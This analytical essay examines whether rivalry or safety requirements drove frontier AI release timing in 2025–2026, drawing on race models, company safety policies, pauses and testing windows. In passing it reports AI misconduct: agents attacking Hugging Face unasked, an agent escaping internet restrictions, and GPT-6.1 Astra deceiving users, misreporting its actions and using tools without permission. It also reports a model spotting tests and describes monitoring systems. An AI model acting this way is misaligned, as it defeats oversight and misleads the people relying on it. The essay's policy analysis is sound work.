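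*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) provides some direct evidence of OpenAI's progress. In this paper, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports internal measurements of how well the company's base models predict text. His measure, log-perplexity, is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the word or piece of code that comes next. On OpenAI's test data, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model that began producing major results in mathematics about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next word or piece of code rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

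Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki credits the faster decline mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation.

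Pachocki explains how OpenAI built stronger models, but not why it released them when it did. He doesn't mention safeguards, which supports the competition view only a little, because a misuse classifier doesn't help a base model predict text and so wouldn't be expected in his explanation.

Better pre-training seems to have given OpenAI larger improvements per model without making its releases more frequent. The time between its flagship releases had already halved in 2025, before pre-training progress sped up, and its main models came further apart after April 2026, when pre-training was improving faster than ever.

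Smaller updates explain the earlier period better. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the measurements show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. (The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.) A developer that can improve a model through post-training can release a better one without waiting for a new base model. Segreto argues that developers also stopped saving their improvements for an annual flagship. As he says, they can make that switch only once, so it is a poor basis for predicting further halvings.

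AI's help with research could be the next thing to speed up releases. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep their coding agents for three months.

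SwiftAlerts believes this could create a loop, because each model helps engineers build the next one sooner. Anthropic's record fits that idea, but OpenAI's doesn't yet, because its main releases came further apart in the same months that its agents' success rates roughly doubled. One reason may be that people at OpenAI moved to other work, so not all the time that agents saved went into launching sooner. The company reports that documented effort on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any of its main research areas.

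### Whether developers speed up together

If competition sets the pace, most developers should speed up at about the same time. That happened in 2025, when the average gap between launches in Epoch's table shortened at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whichever rule one uses. In 2026 developers diverged. Anthropic sped up again, OpenAI roughly held its pace and Google slowed down. xAI's gap lengthened from 70 days in 2025 to 82, and DeepSeek's from 68 to 85. Meta launched three models in four months after a year with none.

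A defender of the competition view can answer that a race doesn't affect all companies equally. In Second Thoughts, only two companies set the pace, and a company that has fallen behind may gain more by releasing a large improvement later than a small one now. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the view harder to test, because almost any pattern of gaps between releases would fit it.

Competition should also make launches bunch together, but there is no sign in the dates that companies time their launches to the day. The six developers had 29 launches between January and mid-August 2026, and there were four dates on which two of them launched. On 5 February, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6. On 9 July, OpenAI and Meta both launched models, a day after xAI. Developers strongly prefer certain weekdays, with 21 of the 29 launches on a Tuesday or a Thursday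 and none on a Monday. Given those preferences, launches scattered at random would share a date about three times. Companies could still be reacting to one another over a week or two.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The companies' own safety policies are better evidence that competition matters. OpenAI's policy lets it adjust its requirements after a rival's high-risk release, but only if it first confirms that the risks have changed, announces the adjustment publicly, judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

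These conditions make the provision narrower than critics sometimes suggest. A rival's ordinary launch doesn't trigger it, and OpenAI can't use it quietly without breaking its own policy. But it still lets OpenAI lower the standard a model must meet in response to a competitor's behaviour, and a lower standard usually leads to an earlier release.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. It had previously pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its rivals did. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported that its revised policy promises to delay development and deployment as needed, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that all the labs give in to their incentives and that Anthropic was merely the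 most striking case because it talked so much about safety.

Anthropic now promises to delay a release only if it has a significant lead, so a close race could free it from that promise. But companies may not act exactly as their policies say. Anthropic paused its general releases later in 2026, in a market where, by Amodei's account, American companies were rarely more than a few months apart. Either Anthropic thought it had a significant lead, or it waited when its policy no longer required it to.

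Neither change depends on a safeguard having made models safer, so a developer that released faster under either one would be responding to rivals rather than offsetting a safety gain.

### What models of a race add

Fudenberg and Koh's model of two companies has a racing equilibrium as well as the pacing equilibrium described earlier. A company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, and a disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate risk both equilibria exist, and at high risk only the pacing equilibrium exists.

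In the racing equilibrium, companies develop at full speed regardless of the state of safety research. Faster safety research then lowers the risk of disaster without changing their speed, which fits the competition view. In the pacing equilibrium, safety research determines how fast they develop. The same two companies can fit either view, depending on what each expects the other to do.

Better safety research can even slow the companies down. In the earlier example, the yearly risk at which pacing becomes worthwhile fell from 5% to 2% when safety research sped up from half of full speed to four fifths. If the actual risk is 4%, that change makes pacing better for the companies than racing, and those that switched would slow from full speed to four fifths of it. But they might keep racing, because neither wants to be the only one to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes a similar problem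 when disaster risk is high relative to profits. Each company then wants to stop only if its rivals stop too, and if they can't observe one another well, each holds out, hoping its rivals will give in first.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the effect of competition. The model covers a future period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule that binds all of them. In Gan's baseline, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if the labs race and about 4% under the common rule.

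In the model, labs race because they prefer to earn money sooner, because each bears only a third of the risk it creates, and because each wants to win the commercial prize before the others. Removing the contest for the prize first eliminates more than nine tenths of the difference in catastrophe risk, but this share depends on the order of removal because the forces reinforce one another. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference, or 44% when the chance of catastrophe under racing is 25% instead of 75%. Adding labs makes each one race harder, as long as the total hazard at a given level of research stays the same.

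These numbers can't show that competition drives real developers, because the result is partly built into the model. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research, then sets the strength of the contest so that they choose that share, which means the contest accounts for whatever the other two forces don't. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as a scenario rather than an estimate. The model does give a reason to doubt that audits alone would slow the race. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, requires safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model each lab gains as much as before from going faster.

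### Rivalry and offsetting together

Gan's model shows how a developer can face strong competition and still speed up because of a safeguard. Each lab adds research until the extra risk outweighs the benefit of finishing a month sooner. In the baseline, the labs stop when one more month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) by 0.083. Impatience and the shared risk account for only 0.0075 of that, and the contest between labs accounts for the rest.

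If a new safeguard halved the hazard at every speed, another month of delay at the old speed would save only about 0.042, too little to be worth the wait. The labs would speed up until a month's delay again saved 0.083, provided that the value of a month's delay rises with speed, as it does in Gan's baseline. This is offsetting, because competition determines how much risk the labs will accept and the safeguard lets them go faster before they reach that level. Rivalry is also why the labs are willing to do so much research.

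Stronger competition doesn't always increase offsetting, however, because the most reckless companies have little caution left to give up, as in the safety-performance tradeoff model. Offsetting should be greatest where rivalry is strong enough to make delay a serious disadvantage but some developers still wait for safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic were in roughly that position in late 2026.

Comparing developers that gained a safeguard with rivals in the same market that did not could separate the effect of safeguards from that of competition. Anthropic sped up its releases in 2026 while Google slowed down, which could be such a case. But release dates don't show which safeguards Anthropic had gained by then, or how much of the speed-up came from AI's growing help with its research.

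Pachocki's proposal for common limits would explicitly link speed to safeguards. He wants frontier developers to agree on a level of capability, measured partly by perplexity, that none of them will cross until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. Developers would then be much less afraid that a rival will press ahead while they wait. Once they met the monitoring target, all of them could move on to the next limit, so better monitoring would speed up the whole industry. According to Exame, no such limit is in force, and developers would first have to agree on how to compare models they test on different data.

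## The case that safety requirements delay releases

On this view, safety requirements delay releases because a model capable enough to be dangerous has to wait until its developer has built a safeguard, tested it and had it approved. That work takes time, staff and computing power that could have gone into the next model. On 18 November 2026, the day after launching a new flagship model, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its requirements slow the pace of model releases. It cited its training pauses and the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

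### What it takes to pass the gate

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. In September 2026 OpenAI added the goal of making a safety case before it trains a frontier model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough to go ahead. Other safety-critical industries, such as aviation, already use them. Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would have to approve. OpenAI calls the safety case an aspiration and concedes that it will be hard to make one as rigorous as an aircraft maker's.

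Safeguards also use computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the unit of text a model produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that all this adds roughly 20% to the inference computing it monitors. (Inference is running a trained model, as opposed to training one.)

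Whether such a cost delays anything depends on where the computing power comes from, which is the subject of a paper by Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Gan's reference lab puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, 45% into serving customers and 5% into safety research. The pace of capability research is

pace = φ(F) × √(xK),

where K is the lab's total computing power, x is the share that goes to capability research, and φ(F) is how productive research is with a model of capability F. The square root means that halving the research share cuts the pace by about 29%, rather than by half.

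Suppose the lab doubles the share of its computing power devoted to safety to 10%. If the extra five points come from capability research, the research share falls from 50% to 45% and development slows by about 5%. In Gan's scenario, the lab's computing power doubles every six months and full-speed development takes 18 months, so the lab would finish about eighteen days late. If the five points come from computing power that serves customers, every capability arrives on its original date but customers get less service. The same calculation applies to OpenAI's monitoring. If the 20% overhead applied to all the research side's work, monitoring would use a sixth of that side's computing power and the lab would finish about a month late. The real delay is probably shorter because the overhead applies only to the inference that OpenAI monitors.

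So a safety requirement measured in chips need not delay anything. In Gan's baseline, a lab that takes the extra safety computing from customers, and spends more of it early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Also allowing cuts to capability research improves on that by less than one percentage point. (As in Gan's paper on racing labs, the 75% is a scenario figure.)

However, taking computing power for safety from customers is better than taking it from research only if customers gain a lot once the period of dangerous development ends and research chips become free to serve them. If research already uses a large enough share of the chips, cutting it causes relatively little delay, and research becomes the better source. Gan reports that one frontier lab's 2026 accounts put at least 73% of its computing costs outside paying customers, which is above the level at which research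 becomes the better source. Customers may also have little computing power to give up. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was straining its capacity, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

If a developer can't release a model until a safeguard is ready, the release can be delayed even when computing power is plentiful, because engineers still have to finish the safeguard. Most of the 2026 delays were of this kind.

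### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. In response, OpenAI halted frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed the blocked jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its policy required. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over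 cyber concerns.

According to details released on 18 August, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Much recent progress has come from this later stage of training, in which a model improves by trial and error. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. Many other Astra jobs stayed paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

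These were all delays to training and testing. They may have delayed GPT-6 Astra, which went to selected customers in early September, but nobody outside OpenAI knows when the company originally planned to launch it.

Later in September OpenAI paused again, this time stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models. An agent in a training exercise had got through a gap in its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, a Turkish report, says the incidents behind the pause also included a leak of users' images and unauthorised access to government websites. At the end of November it was still unclear whether the pause was over. OpenAI launched a new flagship model about eight weeks after the pause began, so either the pause had ended, it didn't cover that model, or the model had already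 finished training.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a delayed release. According to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and did not always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI cancelled the release but kept the base model, the most expensive part of the work, and hoped to put it through more reinforcement learning.

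### Anthropic's delay

Dario Amodei set out the reasoning for a slowdown in his first essay on pacing, published in September. He argued that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then, but that current models are capable enough to study. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided that developers spend the time on alignment.

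Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and a swarm of agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He proposed that developers give outside evaluators employee-like access, and that democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on speed, then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had.

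The second essay, published on 30 November, developed this into five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and set the overall pace of frontier development. Amodei presented Anthropic's own delays as first steps towards following these rules voluntarily.

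The largest step, moving pre-training from November to January, took up staff as well as time. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical employees had already moved from the reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders, were to follow. They were setting up restricted computing clusters to make a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, harder to steal. Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Smaller research projects continued.

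A second measure paused releases. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes it as covering the general release of new advanced models, while Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* describes it as covering some frontier models, until Anthropic gets better at detecting and preventing misuse. The pause can't have applied to every model for long, because Anthropic had announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, as Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports, three weeks before the essay.

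Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained, more capable model to help develop the next one. The company can use the model for safety research as soon as it approves the model for internal use. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models. Even two weeks could matter, because Anthropic's flagship releases came 29 days apart on average in the first half of 2026, by Segreto's count. If every model depended entirely on help from the one before, a 14-day wait would lengthen that gap to 43 days and cut the number of releases by about a third. The true effect is surely much smaller, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

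| Measure | Announced | Length | What it delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment | 18 August | Two weeks | Training |
| OpenAI holds its largest planned run | 18 August | Until 28 August; start not disclosed | Training |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | September | Unclear whether it has ended | Training |
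| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | September | Cancelled | Release |
| Anthropic postpones pre-training | 30 November | At least six weeks | Training |
| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | 30 November | Until misuse detection improves | Release |
| Anthropic waits before a new model helps research its successors | 30 November | 14 days | Internal use |

Most of the announced delays affected training, and only two directly affected releases. Observer's opinion article *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) argues instead that research should continue at full speed and only broad release should wait for thorough testing, as with new drugs. Training pauses are also harder to detect, because outsiders can see whether a model is on the market but learn of a pause only when the company announces it.

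### The releases that went ahead

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November to paying subscribers and to developers who build on its models. It was also a more dangerous model by OpenAI's own ratings, because it was the company's first public model rated High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) gives that rating, along with Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, and reports that OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its filters in response. A sceptic can reasonably say that cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra changed very little.

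But people who think requirements delay releases need only believe that models arrive later, not that releases stop. OpenAI's flagship line went about 75 days without an upgrade, from early September to 17 November. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. If so, customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a new flagship, depending on the planned date. This is one of the few cases in which outsiders know even roughly what the original plan was.

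Competitors overtook OpenAI during the gap. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed it on a general index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. GPT-6 Astra scored about 57 on that index and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 at launch, behind Fable 5.2 at 65. OpenAI might have kept its position with GPT-6.1 Astra, but nobody outside the company knows how that model would have scored.

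OpenAI also withheld less than the headlines suggested. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model it launched alongside the new Astra, replaced a GPT-6.1 Sol, so the company had released the everyday model of the 6.1 generation and withheld only the most powerful one. That seems sensible if the faults were specific to Astra, but most of OpenAI's product range may have continued on schedule.

A harder problem for this view is that developers sometimes release a model when a requirement seems to call for waiting. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. It released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025, but Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that it had not fully kept that promise. A company spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision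 had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic also pointed out that its current policy included capability thresholds for the fourth level, though not the detailed warning tests it had originally promised. The requirement did not delay the release, because Anthropic had changed it first.

GPT-6 Astra is a similar case. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that its testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether it was safe, partly because the model could recognise a test about half the time. OpenAI released it anyway. A requirement can delay a release only if the developer is willing to accept an unwelcome result, and these two cases suggest that the developers are not always willing.

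### Taking the companies' word

Almost everything known about the 2026 pauses comes from the companies that paused, which had reasons to publicise them. Both have used their delays to support proposals for rules that would also bind their rivals. Within hours of Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a call for common safety standards. According to InfoCom's Greek-language report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they cited OpenAI's September pause as the kind of costly choice it must make without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards. Observer notes that China has voiced suspicion that American calls for a slowdown are a coordinated effort to stop it from catching up.

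Investors don't seem to have punished Anthropic for its caution. The company had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, WPXI reported. CNN put the company's value at around $1.3 trillion, so a rise of that size is worth nearly $200 billion. One day proves little because share prices move for many reasons, but a delay that costs months of sales is easier to accept when shareholders are content.

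Companies can also describe an ordinary delay as a safety measure. Anthropic planned to release a model called Opus 3.5 in 2024. By that November, Amodei would say only that it was coming "at some point", and The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* mentions no safety reason. In 2026, a company in the same position could have offered safety as an attractive explanation. OpenAI was considering a safety slowdown in the same weeks that it ran short of computing power. If it had delayed a release, it would be hard for outsiders to tell whether the cause was safety or the shortage.

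Even the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra may have been partly a commercial decision. On CNBC, Altman called it part of the normal course of business and said that the model wouldn't have been good for users. This is plausible because few customers want an agent that misreports what it has done, so a company that cared only about sales might also have cancelled the model. As with RLHF, it is hard to separate safety from product quality.

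Defenders of the companies can answer that reputation alone poorly explains some of what they did. OpenAI withheld a model it could have sold while two rivals passed its flagship. Moving more than 100 people out of model development is also expensive. Anthropic disclosed its delay in its share prospectus, which makes an invented delay unlikely. The delays were therefore probably real, though their length and their effect on release dates are much less certain.

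Evaluators embedded in AI companies could eventually settle some of these questions. Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has delivered the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Press reports of the pauses do not cite any evaluator who checked the dates.

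Government-imposed delays provide evidence that doesn't rely on companies' accounts of their own motives. An executive order of June 2026 directed a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework under which the US government could examine models for up to thirty days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that, while officials were working on the framework, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved organisations for two weeks. These cases show that a government can hold back a frontier model for weeks. But officials published no criteria, and De Mooy thinks the process relied on informal pressure, so it is unclear how far the delays reflected a safety requirement rather than political discretion.

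### Slowing down after a scare

The 2026 pauses also fit risk compensation. If people take more risk when an activity seems safer, they should take less when it seems more dangerous, as drivers do on an icy road. OpenAI paused in August after the attack on Hugging Face and a worrying result for Astra, and again in September after several more incidents. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, who came close to describing this mechanism when she told reporters that the company's requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see".

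Trammell's model makes the same prediction. In the earlier example, a developer with k = 1 thought its safety work was twice as effective as it was (it believed S was 4 when it was 2). It chose C = 3, expecting a 47% chance of avoiding catastrophe when the true chance was 22%. If an incident reveals the mistake, the developer cuts C to 1, which raises the chance to 61%.

The developer ends up safer than it believed it was before the incident. Its preferences haven't changed, though an observer would think it had become very cautious. If it later built safeguards good enough to raise S to 4, it would return to C = 3 and the chance of survival would fall back to 47%. We therefore can't infer much from a slowdown after a scare about whether the company will keep the added safety from better safeguards or give it up to go faster.

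This objection applies to Anthropic's delay too. Amodei insisted that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the November decision, but in his September essay he named the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for slowing down. He urged every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it, and acknowledged similar though less severe incidents at Anthropic. Perceived risk had clearly risen there, even if no new event set off the decision. GPT-6.1 Astra involved no public incident either, but the internal tests that stopped it were evidence of risk.

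A better reply is that some of the requirements existed before the scare. OpenAI's policy already required safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level, and Astra's test results triggered that rule. A written rule can make a company wait even when its leaders would privately accept the risk, whereas Trammell's developer would never wait in that case. This reply is weaker for the other pauses. OpenAI wrote in its August post that it needed an approach beyond its existing framework, and in the weeks after the attack it was defining new security requirements because it had become more worried.

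The two explanations can also describe the same behavior. Suppose a policy forbids releasing any model whose expected harm is above a fixed limit. A model that exceeds the limit has to wait until a safeguard brings its expected harm down to that limit. The developer then releases it and starts on a stronger model, which has to wait for a better safeguard. If developers always release as soon as they are allowed to, every model is released at the maximum permitted expected harm. Better safeguards then lead to earlier releases of stronger models without making any individual release safer. Critics would call this full offsetting, and the developer could truthfully say that its safety requirements had delayed every launch.

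How companies behave once they feel safer would show whether safety requirements or risk compensation better explains the pace of releases. If requirements set the pace, developers should keep meeting the same standard after the memory of the Hugging Face attack has faded, even when that means missing a launch date. Risk compensation predicts that they will speed up as their confidence returns. Altman and Brockman have already proposed something like this for the industry. InfoCom reports that under their plan, the limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities could change as people come to trust the techniques for keeping it safe.

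## How long models are tested before release

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its testers days for work that had once taken months. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the report drew on eight sources and that the testers included staff and outside groups. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says GPT-4 was tested for six months in 2023, while some newer models got less than a week, and quotes a current tester who called the change reckless. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the sources thought OpenAI wanted to release faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

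Testing is an obvious place to save time, because a finished model earns nothing while it is being evaluated. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made it more efficient, as it also argued when it announced its new safety policy that month. Johannes Heidecke, who then led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. He and the testers disagreed about whether OpenAI had given up some safety to launch sooner, but the testers attributed the shorter tests to competition from rivals, not to a new safeguard that had made its models safer.

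### How long evaluators have had

Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (2026) collects the testing windows that developers and evaluators have made public. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and Chen spot-checked and corrected it. He asks anyone who needs verified figures to check the original documents, and this caution is warranted. He credits one sentence about Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the first footnote of a paper by Stein and colleagues, but the same words appear in the first footnote of a different paper, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026). The claim itself is probably still correct, since both works trace it to Anthropic's own system card. Most of the durations in the table below come from Chen's quotations of system cards and METR's reports, and they remain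 provisional until someone checks each one.

The last column gives the durations in working days, counting Monday to Friday and ignoring public holidays. AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, and SecureBio tests models for biological risks.

| Model | Launch | Evaluator | Reported time | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Mostly one week | 5 |
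| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | 11 to 15 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | Up to 7 days | 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
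| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |

These figures measure different things. The six days for o1-preview are the calendar days between METR receiving the model on 3 September 2024 and stopping work on 9 September, three days before the launch. The week for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the working time in which METR did most of its evaluation. For o3, OpenAI's system card gives 15 days and METR gives three weeks, which agree if OpenAI counted working days. The eight days for GPT-5.5 cover only SecureBio's share of the testing, so they don't show how long anyone spent testing for cyberattack capabilities.

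Outside testers had different amounts of time with Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. AISI had three working days, and the US government's equivalent body (CAISI) had a week. Apollo Research received its first version of the model 12 days before launch, but has indicated that it had less time than that for testing. Testers may also spend only part of their access period testing. CAISI had a week with Claude Opus 4.5 as well, but Anthropic's description of that week establishes only two or three days of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

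The six-month figure for GPT-4 is even harder to compare. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before the launch, but the GPT-4 system card doesn't give how long any of them had the model, and individual experts could have had it for much less time. The Financial Times comparison is therefore probably between the length of the whole GPT-4 testing programme and the time individual testers had with o3, which METR had for 15 days.

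GPT-4o is a slightly fairer comparison. Outside testers worked on it from early March to late June 2024, so they had about two and a half months before the launch on 13 May and six weeks after it. OpenAI's testing programmes may well have shortened between 2023 and 2024, then, before any of the testing windows in the table.

### Whether the windows are shrinking

METR had about a week with each of the three earliest models in the table, three weeks with o3 and with GPT-5, and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its time with OpenAI's models therefore grew in the same year that the Financial Times reported a collapse in testing time. Both accounts can be true, because other testers may have had only days with o3. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk incremental improvement on GPT-5, and a small update presumably needs less testing than a new generation, so the shorter window does not suggest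 that testing was careless.

By contrast, AISI's time to test Anthropic's models fell from five or six working days in late 2025 to three in February 2026. The three-day window came just before the launch of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. This fits the view that competition speeds up releases, but it is only one case, and the two companies may not have known each other's plans.

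For the major releases since June 2026, public accounts describe who tested a model more often than for how long.

| Model | Release | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | METR tested the final version and a version without guardrails |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | AISI tested early versions; contractors spent about 100 and 16 hours attacking the safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | US organisations had access before release, but AISI did not |
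| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | AISI tested it before its public release |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | METR evaluated it; the White House reportedly asked Anthropic to keep it from AISI until US officials had tested it |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September | The White House reportedly made the same request to OpenAI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Four outside groups had signed up the day before to assess OpenAI's training and internal use |

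METR listed in detail what OpenAI let it use for GPT-5.6 Sol, but gave no dates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reproduces AISI's findings, which include the computing budget for each attempted cyberattack but no number of days. METR is also publishing fewer reports on individual models because it has turned towards assessing risks inside the companies. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, by METR, lists six evaluation reports in partnership with developers in 2025 and two so far in 2026. Some of METR's other work appears in system cards, but the public record of testing windows has still become thinner while Anthropic's releases have become more frequent.

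AISI's exclusion from Mythos 5.1 was the first time Anthropic had left it out of testing before a release, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic gave similar US organisations access, so it wasn't simply skipping tests to save time, as the drop from six days to three to none might suggest. British officials suspected protectionism. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director asked for the later models to go through US testing first. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The policy can't have been very strict, because AISI tested GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, adds that AISI had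 tested Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had restricted that model to selected US organisations after a government review. Anthropic has not explained why it treated the two Mythos models differently.

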